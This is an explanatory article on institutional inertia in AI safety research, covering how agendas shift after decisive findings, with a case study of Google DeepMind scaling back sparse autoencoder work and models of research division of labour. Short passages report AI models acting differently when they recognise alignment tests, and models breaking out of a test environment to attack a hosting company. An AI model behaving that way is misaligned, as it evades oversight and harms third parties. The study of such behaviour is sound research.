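# Institutional inertia in AI safety research after decisive findings

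## What slows a change of research agenda

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or through behavior their developers didn't intend. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time-equivalent technical staff across companies, universities, nonprofits and a few government bodies. With so few people, it matters a good deal which problems they choose and how soon they leave a problem that is no longer worth their time. Institutional inertia is the delay that occurs when researchers, managers and funders continue a line of work for months or years after they have good evidence for preferring another.

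### Research agendas and reallocation

A research agenda is a sustained programme of work built around a problem, a method or a theory of how the work will reduce risk. In interpretability, for example, researchers try to work out what a neural network computes internally, partly in the hope of spotting a dangerous model before it does damage. A project within that agenda might test one tool on one model and end with a paper. If the tool fails, the project is over, but researchers pursuing the agenda may have plenty of other tools to try.

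The *Shallow Review*, a yearly map of technical AI safety work, sorts the output of the year to November 2025 into about 70 agendas. Its *Methodology* describes an agenda as an abstraction that spans many papers and organisations, held together by similar methods or aims, or by the same circle of leaders and collaborators. Some agendas are much more coherent than others. The review gives Circuits, a line of interpretability work at the AI company Anthropic, as an example of a very coherent one. At the other end it puts "iterative alignment", which means correcting each model's behaviour through further training, and calls it enormous and leaderless. A few people at Anthropic could decide to wind down Circuits, but iterative alignment would shrink only as many separate teams each decided to do less of it.

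Reallocation means moving researchers, money, computing power or management attention from one agenda to another. It can be partial. A laboratory that moves four of its ten interpretability researchers to a different problem has reallocated, even though the old agenda continues. A decisive finding is evidence strong enough to change which agenda a well-informed decision-maker would rank first. It need not prove the old agenda worthless, so a sensible response may well leave some people working on it. The reallocation lag is the time between a decisive finding and the completed move of resources.

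### Who can redirect the work

Researchers decide how to spend their own hours, as far as their employer allows. A team lead sets the tasks of a small group and usually chooses its next hire. A company executive can give or withhold staff and computing power across the firm. A university appoints and promotes academics, admits doctoral students and runs shared computers, but it rarely tells a professor what to study. Funders decide which proposals to pay for and which grants to renew. Often two or more of these have to agree before a group can change its agenda. A professor can decide to change topic in an afternoon, for example, but may need a new grant before the rest of the group can follow.

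In a company, authority over people, money and computing power is concentrated. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that every one to two months he and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects and rank them. They then allocate computing power in a way that makes the priorities clear to a research staff of about 500. Chen said the hardest decisions concern projects the company cannot fund for now. Some researchers do not accept the ranking and try to strike "backroom deals" for chips.

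Since the spreadsheet covers all of OpenAI's projects, safety work, which is a small part of the total, has to compete there with everything else the company wants to build. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. These are rough guesses from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, and are probably too low. One reader put Google DeepMind's team above 40, and the analysis's author conceded that the company figures could be underestimates.

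Academic groups are smaller and more independent. The same analysis lists 12 people in David Bau's interpretability group and 9 in Jacob Steinhardt's group. The professor chooses the direction, but much of the money comes from outside funders, who require a written proposal. One current source is AI Forge, a programme of the US government agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), it offers university-led teams about $1.5 million each over one year for work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance.

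Computing power is the scarcer resource in universities. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) reports an April 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use four GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, for days at a time. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) notes that 85% of the 2024 respondents had no budget for renting more from cloud companies. The survey spread through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so its respondents are not a random sample, and it is more than two years old. Still, the gap between universities and industry is so wide that a better sample would hardly close it.

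*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a National Science Foundation workshop, describes how academics can get computing power through shared campus clusters, national supercomputers, cloud credits and joint projects with companies. A joint project can give them access to clusters of hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. Researchers can also pay to send questions to a company's model, but without access to the model itself they cannot do some kinds of research on it, such as interpretability. An academic who wants to move to an agenda that needs large models may therefore have to find a partner as well as a grant.

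Nonprofit laboratories fall between the two. A director can reassign staff without worrying about product launches or doctoral theses, but the salaries depend on donors. FAR.AI, a nonprofit safety laboratory, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had obtained commitments of more than $30 million from several funders in 2025. The biggest donor in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its head of AI safety grantmaking reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and expects the total to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Some grants are large enough to reshape an organisation. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against their operators,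 is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving also encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries, so a nonprofit with strong backing may be far better equipped than a university group of the same size.

These institutions overlap. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helps run the Alignment Project, a fund whose backers include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Along with money, successful applicants get computing power from Amazon. The fund's call for proposals, *The Alignment Project*, advertises this computing power as going "beyond typical academic reach". A professor with one of these grants can use some of a company's resources but can't reassign 500 people, as an executive can.

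### Four stages of the lag

A change of agenda goes through four stages, and any of them can hold it up.

First, researchers have to hear of the finding, believe it and accept that it bears on their own work. Publication alone does not ensure this. The *Shallow Review* looked for critiques of the agendas on its map by searching citations and links and by collecting them by hand, and found technical critiques somewhat rare. It warns that its coverage is poor, so it may have missed some. Either way, a researcher who keeps up with the literature could easily miss the case against an agenda.

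Then someone with authority over resources has to decide to move them, and how long this takes depends heavily on who that is. OpenAI's executives revisit their ranking every month or two. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute of mathematicians 12 days after first talking with its founder, Jacob Tsimerman. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mostly supports academic research, closed a call on trustworthy AI in May 2026 and planned to decide in the summer, but Manifund found no announced awardees on 1 November.

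A group then has to release the resources it has committed to the old agenda. A doctoral student may be halfway through a thesis on the old topic, a grant may pay for particular experiments, or a team may have promised a tool to people who now rely on it. In principle, a company can order an end to most of these commitments, but a university group usually has to wait for some of them to run out.

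The last stage of the lag is learning the new work. Researchers who have changed agenda need to read a new literature, build new tools and make beginners' mistakes before they can contribute much. Money shortens this stage only up to a point. One reason Coefficient Giving gives for spending early is that organisations "need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans". Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI had spent half a year building up its strength in pre-training, the first and largest phase of training a model. That was capabilities work with the leadership's full backing, and a safety team with less support would probably not go faster.

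An invented example shows how the stages add up. Suppose a university group studies a tool for reading the inside of neural networks, and another laboratory shows that the tool misses the very behaviour the group hoped to catch. The group takes 3 months to repeat the experiment and accept the result. It spends 2 months choosing a new agenda. Another 9 months go by while students finish their papers and the current grant runs down, and the group then needs 6 months to learn the new methods. If each stage starts only when the one before it has ended, the lag is

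3 + 2 + 9 + 6 = 20 months.

The decision took only 2 of the 20 months the group needed to change its agenda. An instant decision would still have left 18 months of work, though the group might look indecisive to an outsider. Halving the 9-month release stage would save four and a half months.

Stages can overlap in practice, which shortens the total lag. If the students in the example began learning the new methods while finishing the old papers, the last two stages would take 9 months together and the lag would fall to 14 months. Learning faster would not reduce it further, because everyone would still be waiting for the old commitments to end. The slowest stage may also differ between institutions. Where executives can move chips and staff within weeks, release from old commitments may be quick, and getting people to accept the finding could take longer.

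### Announced changes and real ones

Measuring a lag requires knowing when resources moved, and announcements are a poor guide to that. An organisation can declare a new priority while its researchers continue the same experiments, or move half its people to new work without announcing it. It can also close a team but keep its work going. Better evidence is how people spend their time, what the money funds and which projects use the computing power.

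A reorganisation can change the name of the team people work in without changing their work. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had closed a team created in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, and had transferred its seven employees to other teams. The transfer alone does not show whether they took up different work.

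The second case is less clear. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, explains that the two accounts agree on much of the arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin thinks the real change is the loss of a single team that looked at all the risks together, while OpenAI maintains that the team still exists and that its research leaders all report to the head of safety. Dating a reallocation from the headline could therefore mean counting a move of people and money that never happened.

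A company can also reassign staff without closing a team. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI assigned a quarter of its production engineers to secure its own systems. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the move in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. These were engineers protecting infrastructure, not researchers changing agenda, but the case shows that an executive, unlike a professor, can order this kind of transfer.

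A project can also stop without its staff moving to anything better. They may start a near copy of it under another name, or drift between small tasks until they have a new plan. Stopping a project frees resources, but reallocation is complete only when another agenda has them. A lack of publications is also weak evidence that an agenda has stopped. The *Shallow Review* has a "graveyard" for agendas known to be inactive and a separate list for those that published nothing during the year but continue in private. For most of the quiet agendas, its team asked the people involved before choosing a list.

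Researchers can be slow to change agendas because they would lose output, time, money or standing by moving, because they are attached to work they have already invested in, and because the publication system rewards familiar topics. Multi-year grants, dependence on a few funders, commitments on hiring and computing power, and public promises also constrain organisations. Some delay is reasonable, since a field can gain from a few people who keep testing an idea after most of their colleagues have abandoned it.

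## When evidence against an agenda is strong enough to act on

Judging whether a group was slow to leave an agenda requires knowing when it first had good reason to leave. That moment comes with a decisive finding, after which a well-informed decision-maker would rank another agenda first. Because this definition compares agendas, evidence against one agenda can't show by itself that a group should leave it. The same result may justify switching for a laboratory that has a promising alternative but not for one that doesn't.

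An agenda can survive the refutation of a claim if its value never depended on that claim. Suppose a monitoring tool's developers say that it catches every dangerous request, and someone finds one that it misses. The claim is false, but the tool may still be the best available. An agenda can also stop being worth pursuing without any refutation, for instance when a cheaper tool does the same job better.

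A single failed experiment rarely changes the ranking of research agendas, because experiments fail for many ordinary reasons, such as a bug, a small dataset or a badly chosen task. It might change the ranking if the top two agendas were already close.

Circumstances can also change the ranking while the evidence about a method stays the same. If next year's models work for hours on their own, a method for explaining how a model reads one sentence may matter less, even though it works as well as before. That is a good reason to switch to other work, but anyone measuring the reallocation lag would then have to count it from when those models arrived, not from the last disappointing experiment.

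### Where the fault lies when a test fails

Researchers who want to keep an agenda after a failed test can usually find something else to blame, and sometimes they are right to. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that an experiment in physics can never condemn one hypothesis alone. To predict anything, a physicist has to combine the hypothesis with many others, including theories about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, at least one of these hypotheses is false, but the physicist cannot tell from the experiment which one.

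Duhem's example is the theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. The version that Newton and his successors developed implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault measured the two speeds and found that light is slower in water. Something in Newton's system was therefore wrong, but it could have been either the projectiles or an assumption about the forces that water exerts on them. Duhem thought that determined physicists could have kept the projectiles and built a different optics that agreed with Foucault's result. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who must guess at the cause of an illness from the symptoms, rather than a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart.

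Sometimes the auxiliary assumption really is at fault. Gillies gives the example of Uranus, which did not follow the orbit astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory of gravity. Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and rejected the assumption that there were no further planets, and their work led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846.

Duhem thought physicists had to use "good sense" to decide when to give up a theory. They can keep adding corrections forever without violating logic, but at some point this becomes unreasonable. Biot kept adding hypotheses to defend the projectile theory of light and stopped only after Foucault's measurement, although he wasn't strictly obliged to stop even then. Laudan defends the same view in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, arguing that there may be no good reason to hold a hypothesis even if someone could conceivably reconcile it with the evidence.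 But people come to this judgment at different times, and Duhem expected vanity to delay them.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered a criterion that is easier to check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he judged whole research programmes, each of which has a "hard core" of central claims and a belt of auxiliary hypotheses. Researchers may change the belt to protect the core. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that neither its predecessors nor its rivals predicted, and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its repairs predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. The extra planet was a progressive repair because astronomers could look for it and find it.

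The number of repairs to an agenda matters less than what they produce. Lakatos also thought that a degenerating programme could recover, so his test can't justify closing an agenda for good, but it can help a research director with the smaller decision of where to assign the next researcher.

### What one result is worth, and what several are worth

The possibility that an auxiliary assumption is to blame limits how far one result should change anyone's mind. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the limit explicit. Suppose a decision-maker gives a method a probability of 0.4 of proving transformative, in the sense that it would make many other safety problems much easier. The method then fails a test. The decision-maker thinks that failure had a probability of 0.8 if the method is not transformative and 0.2 if it is, since even an excellent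 method can fail on a poor task. The failure is thus four times likelier if the method will not prove transformative, and the new probability is

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.56 ≈ 0.14.

Whether this result is decisive depends on the alternative. Suppose a year's work on the method is worth 10 units if it proves transformative and 1 if it doesn't, while a year on a rival agenda is reliably worth 3. Before the test, the method was worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 units, more than the rival. Afterwards it is worth about 2.3, so the rival is the better choice. If the rival were worth only 2 units, the same result would not have changed the ranking.

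The same factor of four applies to each further failure only if the failures are independent once one knows whether the method is transformative. Three failures would then bring the probability down to about 0.01. But failures in a small field are rarely independent in this way. Several teams may have tested the same trained copy of a tool on the same model, and if that copy is faulty, all their tests will fail, however good the method is.

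The second failure should therefore count only for what it adds to the first. Suppose that, given the earlier results, the second and third failures are each only 1.5 times as likely if the method is not transformative as if it is. The probability after all three is then about 0.07, nearly seven times the figure from naive multiplication. Nobody can measure a number like 1.5 very exactly, but a decision-maker will make a smaller mistake by asking what the studies have in common than by treating each failure as independent evidence.

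### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2025 and published its reasons in unusual detail, so the case is a good test of the definition.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers known as activations. A single number in the list usually responds to several unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one by one is not much help. An SAE is a tool that breaks this activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the approximation as a sum,

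x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where x is the list of activations, each d is a direction that stands for one feature, and each z is the strength of that feature. There are many more features than activations, but for any given piece of text almost all the strengths are zero. In the standard form, training minimises the error in reconstructing x plus a penalty on the size of the strengths. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to find. Researchers look afterwards at the texts that activate a feature and try to describe what these have in common, often with another language model's help.

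Unlike an SAE, a linear probe starts with a concept that researchers have chosen. They collect labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates them. A dense probe uses all the activations. Researchers can also build a probe on an SAE's features. A k-sparse SAE probe uses only k of those features, so a 1-sparse probe relies on a single feature. Probes take little compute, but they find only what someone thought to look for, while an SAE might find a concept that nobody expected.

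In a progress update from the first half of 2024, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. The team spent much of that year on this work. It judged progress mainly by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of active features, though it was never clear how accurate the reconstruction had to be.

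Other common measures had a similar weakness. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. In many settings, automatic scores for how well a description fits a feature were about as high as for trained models. But features from the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens (words or pieces of words), while features from the later layers of trained models were less tied to particular tokens. SAEs could therefore be picking up something real in trained models, but a high average score did not prove that they were.

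### The harmful-intent experiment

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more demanding test of SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make possible something that was hard to do without them. They tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks, which are worded to trick a model into answering a request it would normally refuse.

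They expected SAE probes to do well on unfamiliar prompts. A dense probe has a lot of freedom and may fit accidental patterns in its training data. They thought a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be more likely to detect the harmful intent itself.

For training, the team took harmful prompts from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca. The main test was out-of-distribution, meaning that its data differed in kind from the training data. It combined harmful requests from a third dataset, AdvBench, with internal chat data and harmless prompts that models often refuse because they sound toxic. The team also disguised some prompts with jailbreaks. Four jailbreaks appeared in training, and two others appeared only in the out-of-distribution test. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as counting its words (in training) or copying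 it in capital letters (in the test). There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test. All the activations came from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

The team scored each probe by the probability that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Dense linear probes scored 1.0 in training and about 0.999 out of distribution. The 1-sparse SAE probes were much worse and could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probes fitted the training data and handled new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than dense probes on the out-of-distribution set, the reverse of what the team had predicted.

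The researchers then looked for a faulty auxiliary assumption, as Duhem would have expected. Their SAEs had been trained on ordinary text rather than a chat model's conversations, so they may have lacked the right features. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probes. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked no better.

Another check suggested that the problem lay in the SAEs themselves. The team trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals. Performance barely dropped on the training data, but the out-of-distribution score fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with fine-tuned SAEs. The reconstructions had evidently lost information that a probe needs to recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts.

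Several explanations remained. The SAEs might have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly, in which case better training could fix the problem. Or harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and even a perfect SAE would then not provide a short list of features to use. The researchers suspected a mixture and said they were less sure than before that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe at this task.

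The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs. While examining SAE features, the team noticed that one that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two training datasets, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final test, which presumably helped the dense probes too.

### From a bad result to a change of direction

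Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They changed direction because other studies had found similar results.

The most thorough of these was by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025). They tested whether adding SAE probes would help a researcher who already had five ordinary kinds of probe. For each of 113 classification datasets, they picked the probe that did best on validation data and then scored it on held-out examples. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help on average when data were scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong.

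On eight datasets with unfamiliar test data, the SAE probes often did worse than a standard linear probe. In one dataset, a single SAE feature recognised the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, but its score dropped to 0.64 when the prompts were translated into French.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes. The Anthropic probes used every token in a prompt, not just the last one. When SAE probes could do this, the share of datasets on which they won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once ordinary probes also had a good way to use every token, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing SAE probes with weak baselines.

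This evidence is strong, but it overlaps heavily with Google DeepMind's own. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both studies, and both studies used Gemma 2 9B models and SAEs from Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024. A flaw in those SAEs could have spoiled both sets of results. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on a Llama model with another group's SAEs, which makes this less likely.

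The team also cited work on other tasks. One group had found SAEs worse than simpler methods at making a model forget knowledge about bioweapons, though that group also included one of the March post's authors. Another had found them disappointing for steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). A failure on steering is stronger evidence against SAEs in general than another failure on probing would be, because fewer shared assumptions could explain both results.

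In a discussion of the post, one team member gave two further reasons. Researchers kept finding more flaws in SAEs, such as missing features and features that failed to respond when they should, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it "should not be this hard to find good use cases".

Lakatos's test gives a similar result. Since 2023, researchers had designed new SAE architectures, many of them with better reconstruction scores. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight and found a slight upward trend in probing performance that was not statistically significant. The new designs had improved the measure that SAE researchers were optimising but little else. One exception was the Matryoshka SAE, from December 2024, which had made real progress on a known flaw. Smith and colleagues thought more work of that kind was worthwhile.

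In the March post, the team accordingly announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". It planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before they answer, and how training changes a model. The team said the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but did not say that they were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. By the definition used here, the combined evidence was decisive for this team because it changed the team's top priority, even though it did not refute the old agenda.

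In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained a broader change in the team's work. The team had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks and now preferred problems with a more direct bearing on the safety of advanced AI. This time, disappointing progress was only one reason. Another was that models had changed. They now showed behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested, and most existing interpretability methods worked poorly on long chains of reasoning and on models that act in complex environments. These changes would have been a reason to change direction even if SAEs had done somewhat better in the probing tests.

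The post also describes a new case where SAEs could have proved useful. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in the company's existing alignment tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers there suppressed this awareness by subtracting a direction from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from one pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, although a year earlier Google DeepMind's team would have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier.

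The lag is hard to date in this case. The team announced its decision within about a month of the February paper, which is very fast, but two of its members had helped write that paper and knew the results before anyone else. The team also thinks it would have learned much more in 2024 if it had tested SAEs on practical tasks (now called "proxy tasks") instead of measuring reconstruction. Measuring the lag from the decisive finding leaves out any time when a group could have run the decisive experiment but didn't. Here, that time may well have been longer than the lag itself.

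### Disagreement over what the probing test showed

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, accepted the results but disputed the team's conclusion. He argued that even an SAE that split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts might not give probes that generalise better than dense ones. On his reading, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. The failure of that claim about classification counts against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs.

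Marks proposed a fairer test, in which a person reads the feature descriptions and decides which features a classifier may use. His earlier work had removed gender bias from a classifier this way, without data labelled by gender. But he conceded that a simpler method based on deleting gendered words had since done well on the same task.

The team member answered that people who justify SAEs by their practical value must show that SAEs help with tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. Coming a close second would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, whatever the reason.

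Both arguments seem right, and they concern different decisions. Marks's point makes the experiment much weaker evidence about the quality of SAEs than its dramatic numbers might suggest. But a manager assigning researchers needs to know what SAEs will contribute, and for detecting known kinds of harm, a linear probe worked better and took fewer resources. Marks agreed that people should update a lot if they had hoped SAEs would explain a model's workings fully and accurately. He had never expected that much, so the same evidence changed his view less.

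The team still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour and for finding accidental patterns in datasets, as with the question marks, although Kantamneni and colleagues did something similar with ordinary probes. By December it described SAEs as a powerful tool for discovering things that researchers hadn't thought to look for. Its examples included features that show whether a model recognises a person or place, and the extraction of a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. It also noted a counterexample to its own probing results, a study in which SAE probes were better at detecting personal information, except on English-only data. Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the 2024 collection, was announced on 22 December 2025, three weeks after the strategy post.

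### Comparisons with random features

Later evidence has mostly made the case for SAEs look weaker. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check whether SAEs recovered those features. In the more realistic version, where some features are far more common than others, all four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features it is supposed to find.

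They then compared ordinary SAEs, trained on real language models, with versions that could learn very little. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point throughout training. These constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a probe used a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a fact without disturbing others.

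"Close" is loose here, because the rule still let each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees. With directions fixed completely at random, reconstruction fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and fact-editing from above 0.7 to around 0.6, though probing with a single feature held up well. Learning the directions therefore achieves something, but the standard tests are poor at showing how much. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of those tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

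These results mainly weaken the evidence that had favoured SAEs in the ranking of agendas. Good scores for reconstruction and interpretability had encouraged people to invest in SAEs, and those scores now justify less confidence. The experiments did not test whether SAEs help researchers find behaviour they hadn't anticipated, which is the use that Google DeepMind's team still rates most highly. A group that studies SAEs for that purpose could reasonably continue despite all of these results.

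## When persistence by some researchers helps the whole field

Even after a decisive finding, not everyone should move to the agenda that now ranks first. Once fifty people are working on the best idea, the fifty-first may add little and could contribute more to the second-best. Someone who keeps studying SAEs after the disappointing tests could be making a poor individual bet and still improve the field's chances of success.

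*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) illustrates the conflict with a story about eighteenth-century chemists. Suppose that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence favours the phlogiston theory of burning over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reverses the two numbers. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all switch as soon as they hear the result. Each has behaved rationally, but the whole community is now working on a theory that is barely ahead. Kitcher thought the community would do better if some chemists were slower to see the merits of the new theory.

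Kitcher also gave a real case from the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be large enough to move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher was glad they did, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

A researcher can also work on a theory without believing it. This would be odd for someone working alone, since a theory that is probably false will probably lead to more falsehoods, but it can make sense in a community because other people are already working on the more likely theory.

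### Splitting a workforce between two methods

Kitcher's simplest model concerns chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, which everyone agrees is more promising, or they can guess at structures and build models of them. If n chemists use a method, its chance of success is

p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the chance it would have with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. Each new chemist adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two. With N chemists in all, the best number to put on the first method is

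n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

or all of them if the formula gives more than N.

With 100 chemists, p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.2, the best split is about 52 to 48, which gives the community a 90% chance of success, compared with 60% if all 100 used crystallography. The split is almost even, although one method is twice as promising, because ten people are enough to realise 86% of a method's potential when k is 0.2. Most of the 100 therefore add little whichever method they use. If k were only 0.005, a method's chance of success would rise so slowly with each added person that all 100 should use crystallography.

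### Credit for being first

The chemists might split up without being told to. Suppose each wants a prize for finding the structure, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. With all 100 on crystallography, each has a 0.6% chance. The first to leave would have a 5.4% chance, so people keep leaving until nobody can gain by it, at a split of about 67 to 33. The community's chance of success is then still almost exactly 90%. Kitcher concluded that ambition can sometimes serve a scientific community better than a disinterested search for the truth.

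In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens applied this reasoning to the priority rule, which gives credit for a discovery to the first person to make it and little or none to everyone else working on it. The rule gives researchers a reason to avoid a crowded programme unless its prospects are good enough to make up for the competition. Strevens argued that it suits problems where a second success adds little to the first, as when two teams work out the same structure.

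Credit is an unreliable way to distribute effort. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) examines how the priority rule can fail and leave far too many researchers on one programme. Oren showed that dividing credit equally among those who succeed generally leads to a choice of projects that is not the best for society. Giving some questions more credit than they deserve can make a community more productive.

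Being second may also matter less than the theory assumes. Stein (2021) found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.5% less likely to publish, though they received 20% fewer citations. If the penalty for being second is this small, researchers have less reason to leave a crowded agenda.

Credit also depends on who hears about a discovery. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, simulated a community of 100 in which news of a discovery spread from person to person. When two people made the same discovery, the better connected one was more likely to get the credit. New researchers chose a programme partly by how likely people like them were to be credited there. A community that began with the best possible split of researchers between programmes soon moved away from it.

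Deciding which agenda is ahead raises a further problem for the field. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that the case for the priority rule assumes published findings will hold up. The rule gives researchers little reason to check, since repeating someone else's experiment can't make them first.

### Zollman's network model

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, studied another way a field can go wrong: bad luck leads researchers to give up the better option. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) re-examines Zollman's model and describes how it works.

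Each researcher can use option A or option B. Everyone knows that A works 50% of the time. B is new, and researchers know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. The true rate is 50.1%, so B is slightly better. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. In every round, those above 0.5 try B 1,000 times and the rest use A. They all then use Bayes's theorem to revise their beliefs based on their own results and those of their contacts, and choose again.

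Suppose a researcher whose belief is 0.52 tries B and gets 480 successes, when the expected number is 501. A result this low or lower occurs about one time in ten. The result is about 0.85 times as likely if B is better as if it is worse, so the odds in favour of B fall from 0.52/0.48 ≈ 1.08 to about 0.92, and the belief falls to 0.48. The researcher now switches to A, and so does any contact who saw only this result and whose belief was between 0.5 and 0.54.

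Researchers learn nothing about B by using A. If everyone's belief that B is better falls below 0.5, nobody tests B any more, and the group uses the worse option permanently. This is most likely to happen when all the researchers see all the results, because one unlucky batch can then discourage everyone at once. If they are arranged in a ring and hear only from their two neighbours, the same batch reaches three people. The others continue to test B, and their better results can eventually persuade those who stopped to try it again. Zollman found that rings took longer to agree than fully connected groups but were more often right.

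Stubbornness can protect a group in the same way. If researchers start with strong opinions, a single misleading batch of results won't change their minds, so they can safely share everything they find. But combining stubbornness with poor communication is a mistake, because disagreement is useful only if it ends. In Zollman's simulations, groups with both often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds.

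Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it around 1980. They were right, and the field might have saved a good deal of time if a few more bacteriologists had persisted in the 1950s.

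### How far the result extends

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with many other settings and found that poor communication helped only on hard problems, with few researchers, small batches of data and two nearly equal options. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials a round, the advantage was below two percentage points when B's success rate was 51%, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups had so much data that almost everyone ended up with the better option anyway.

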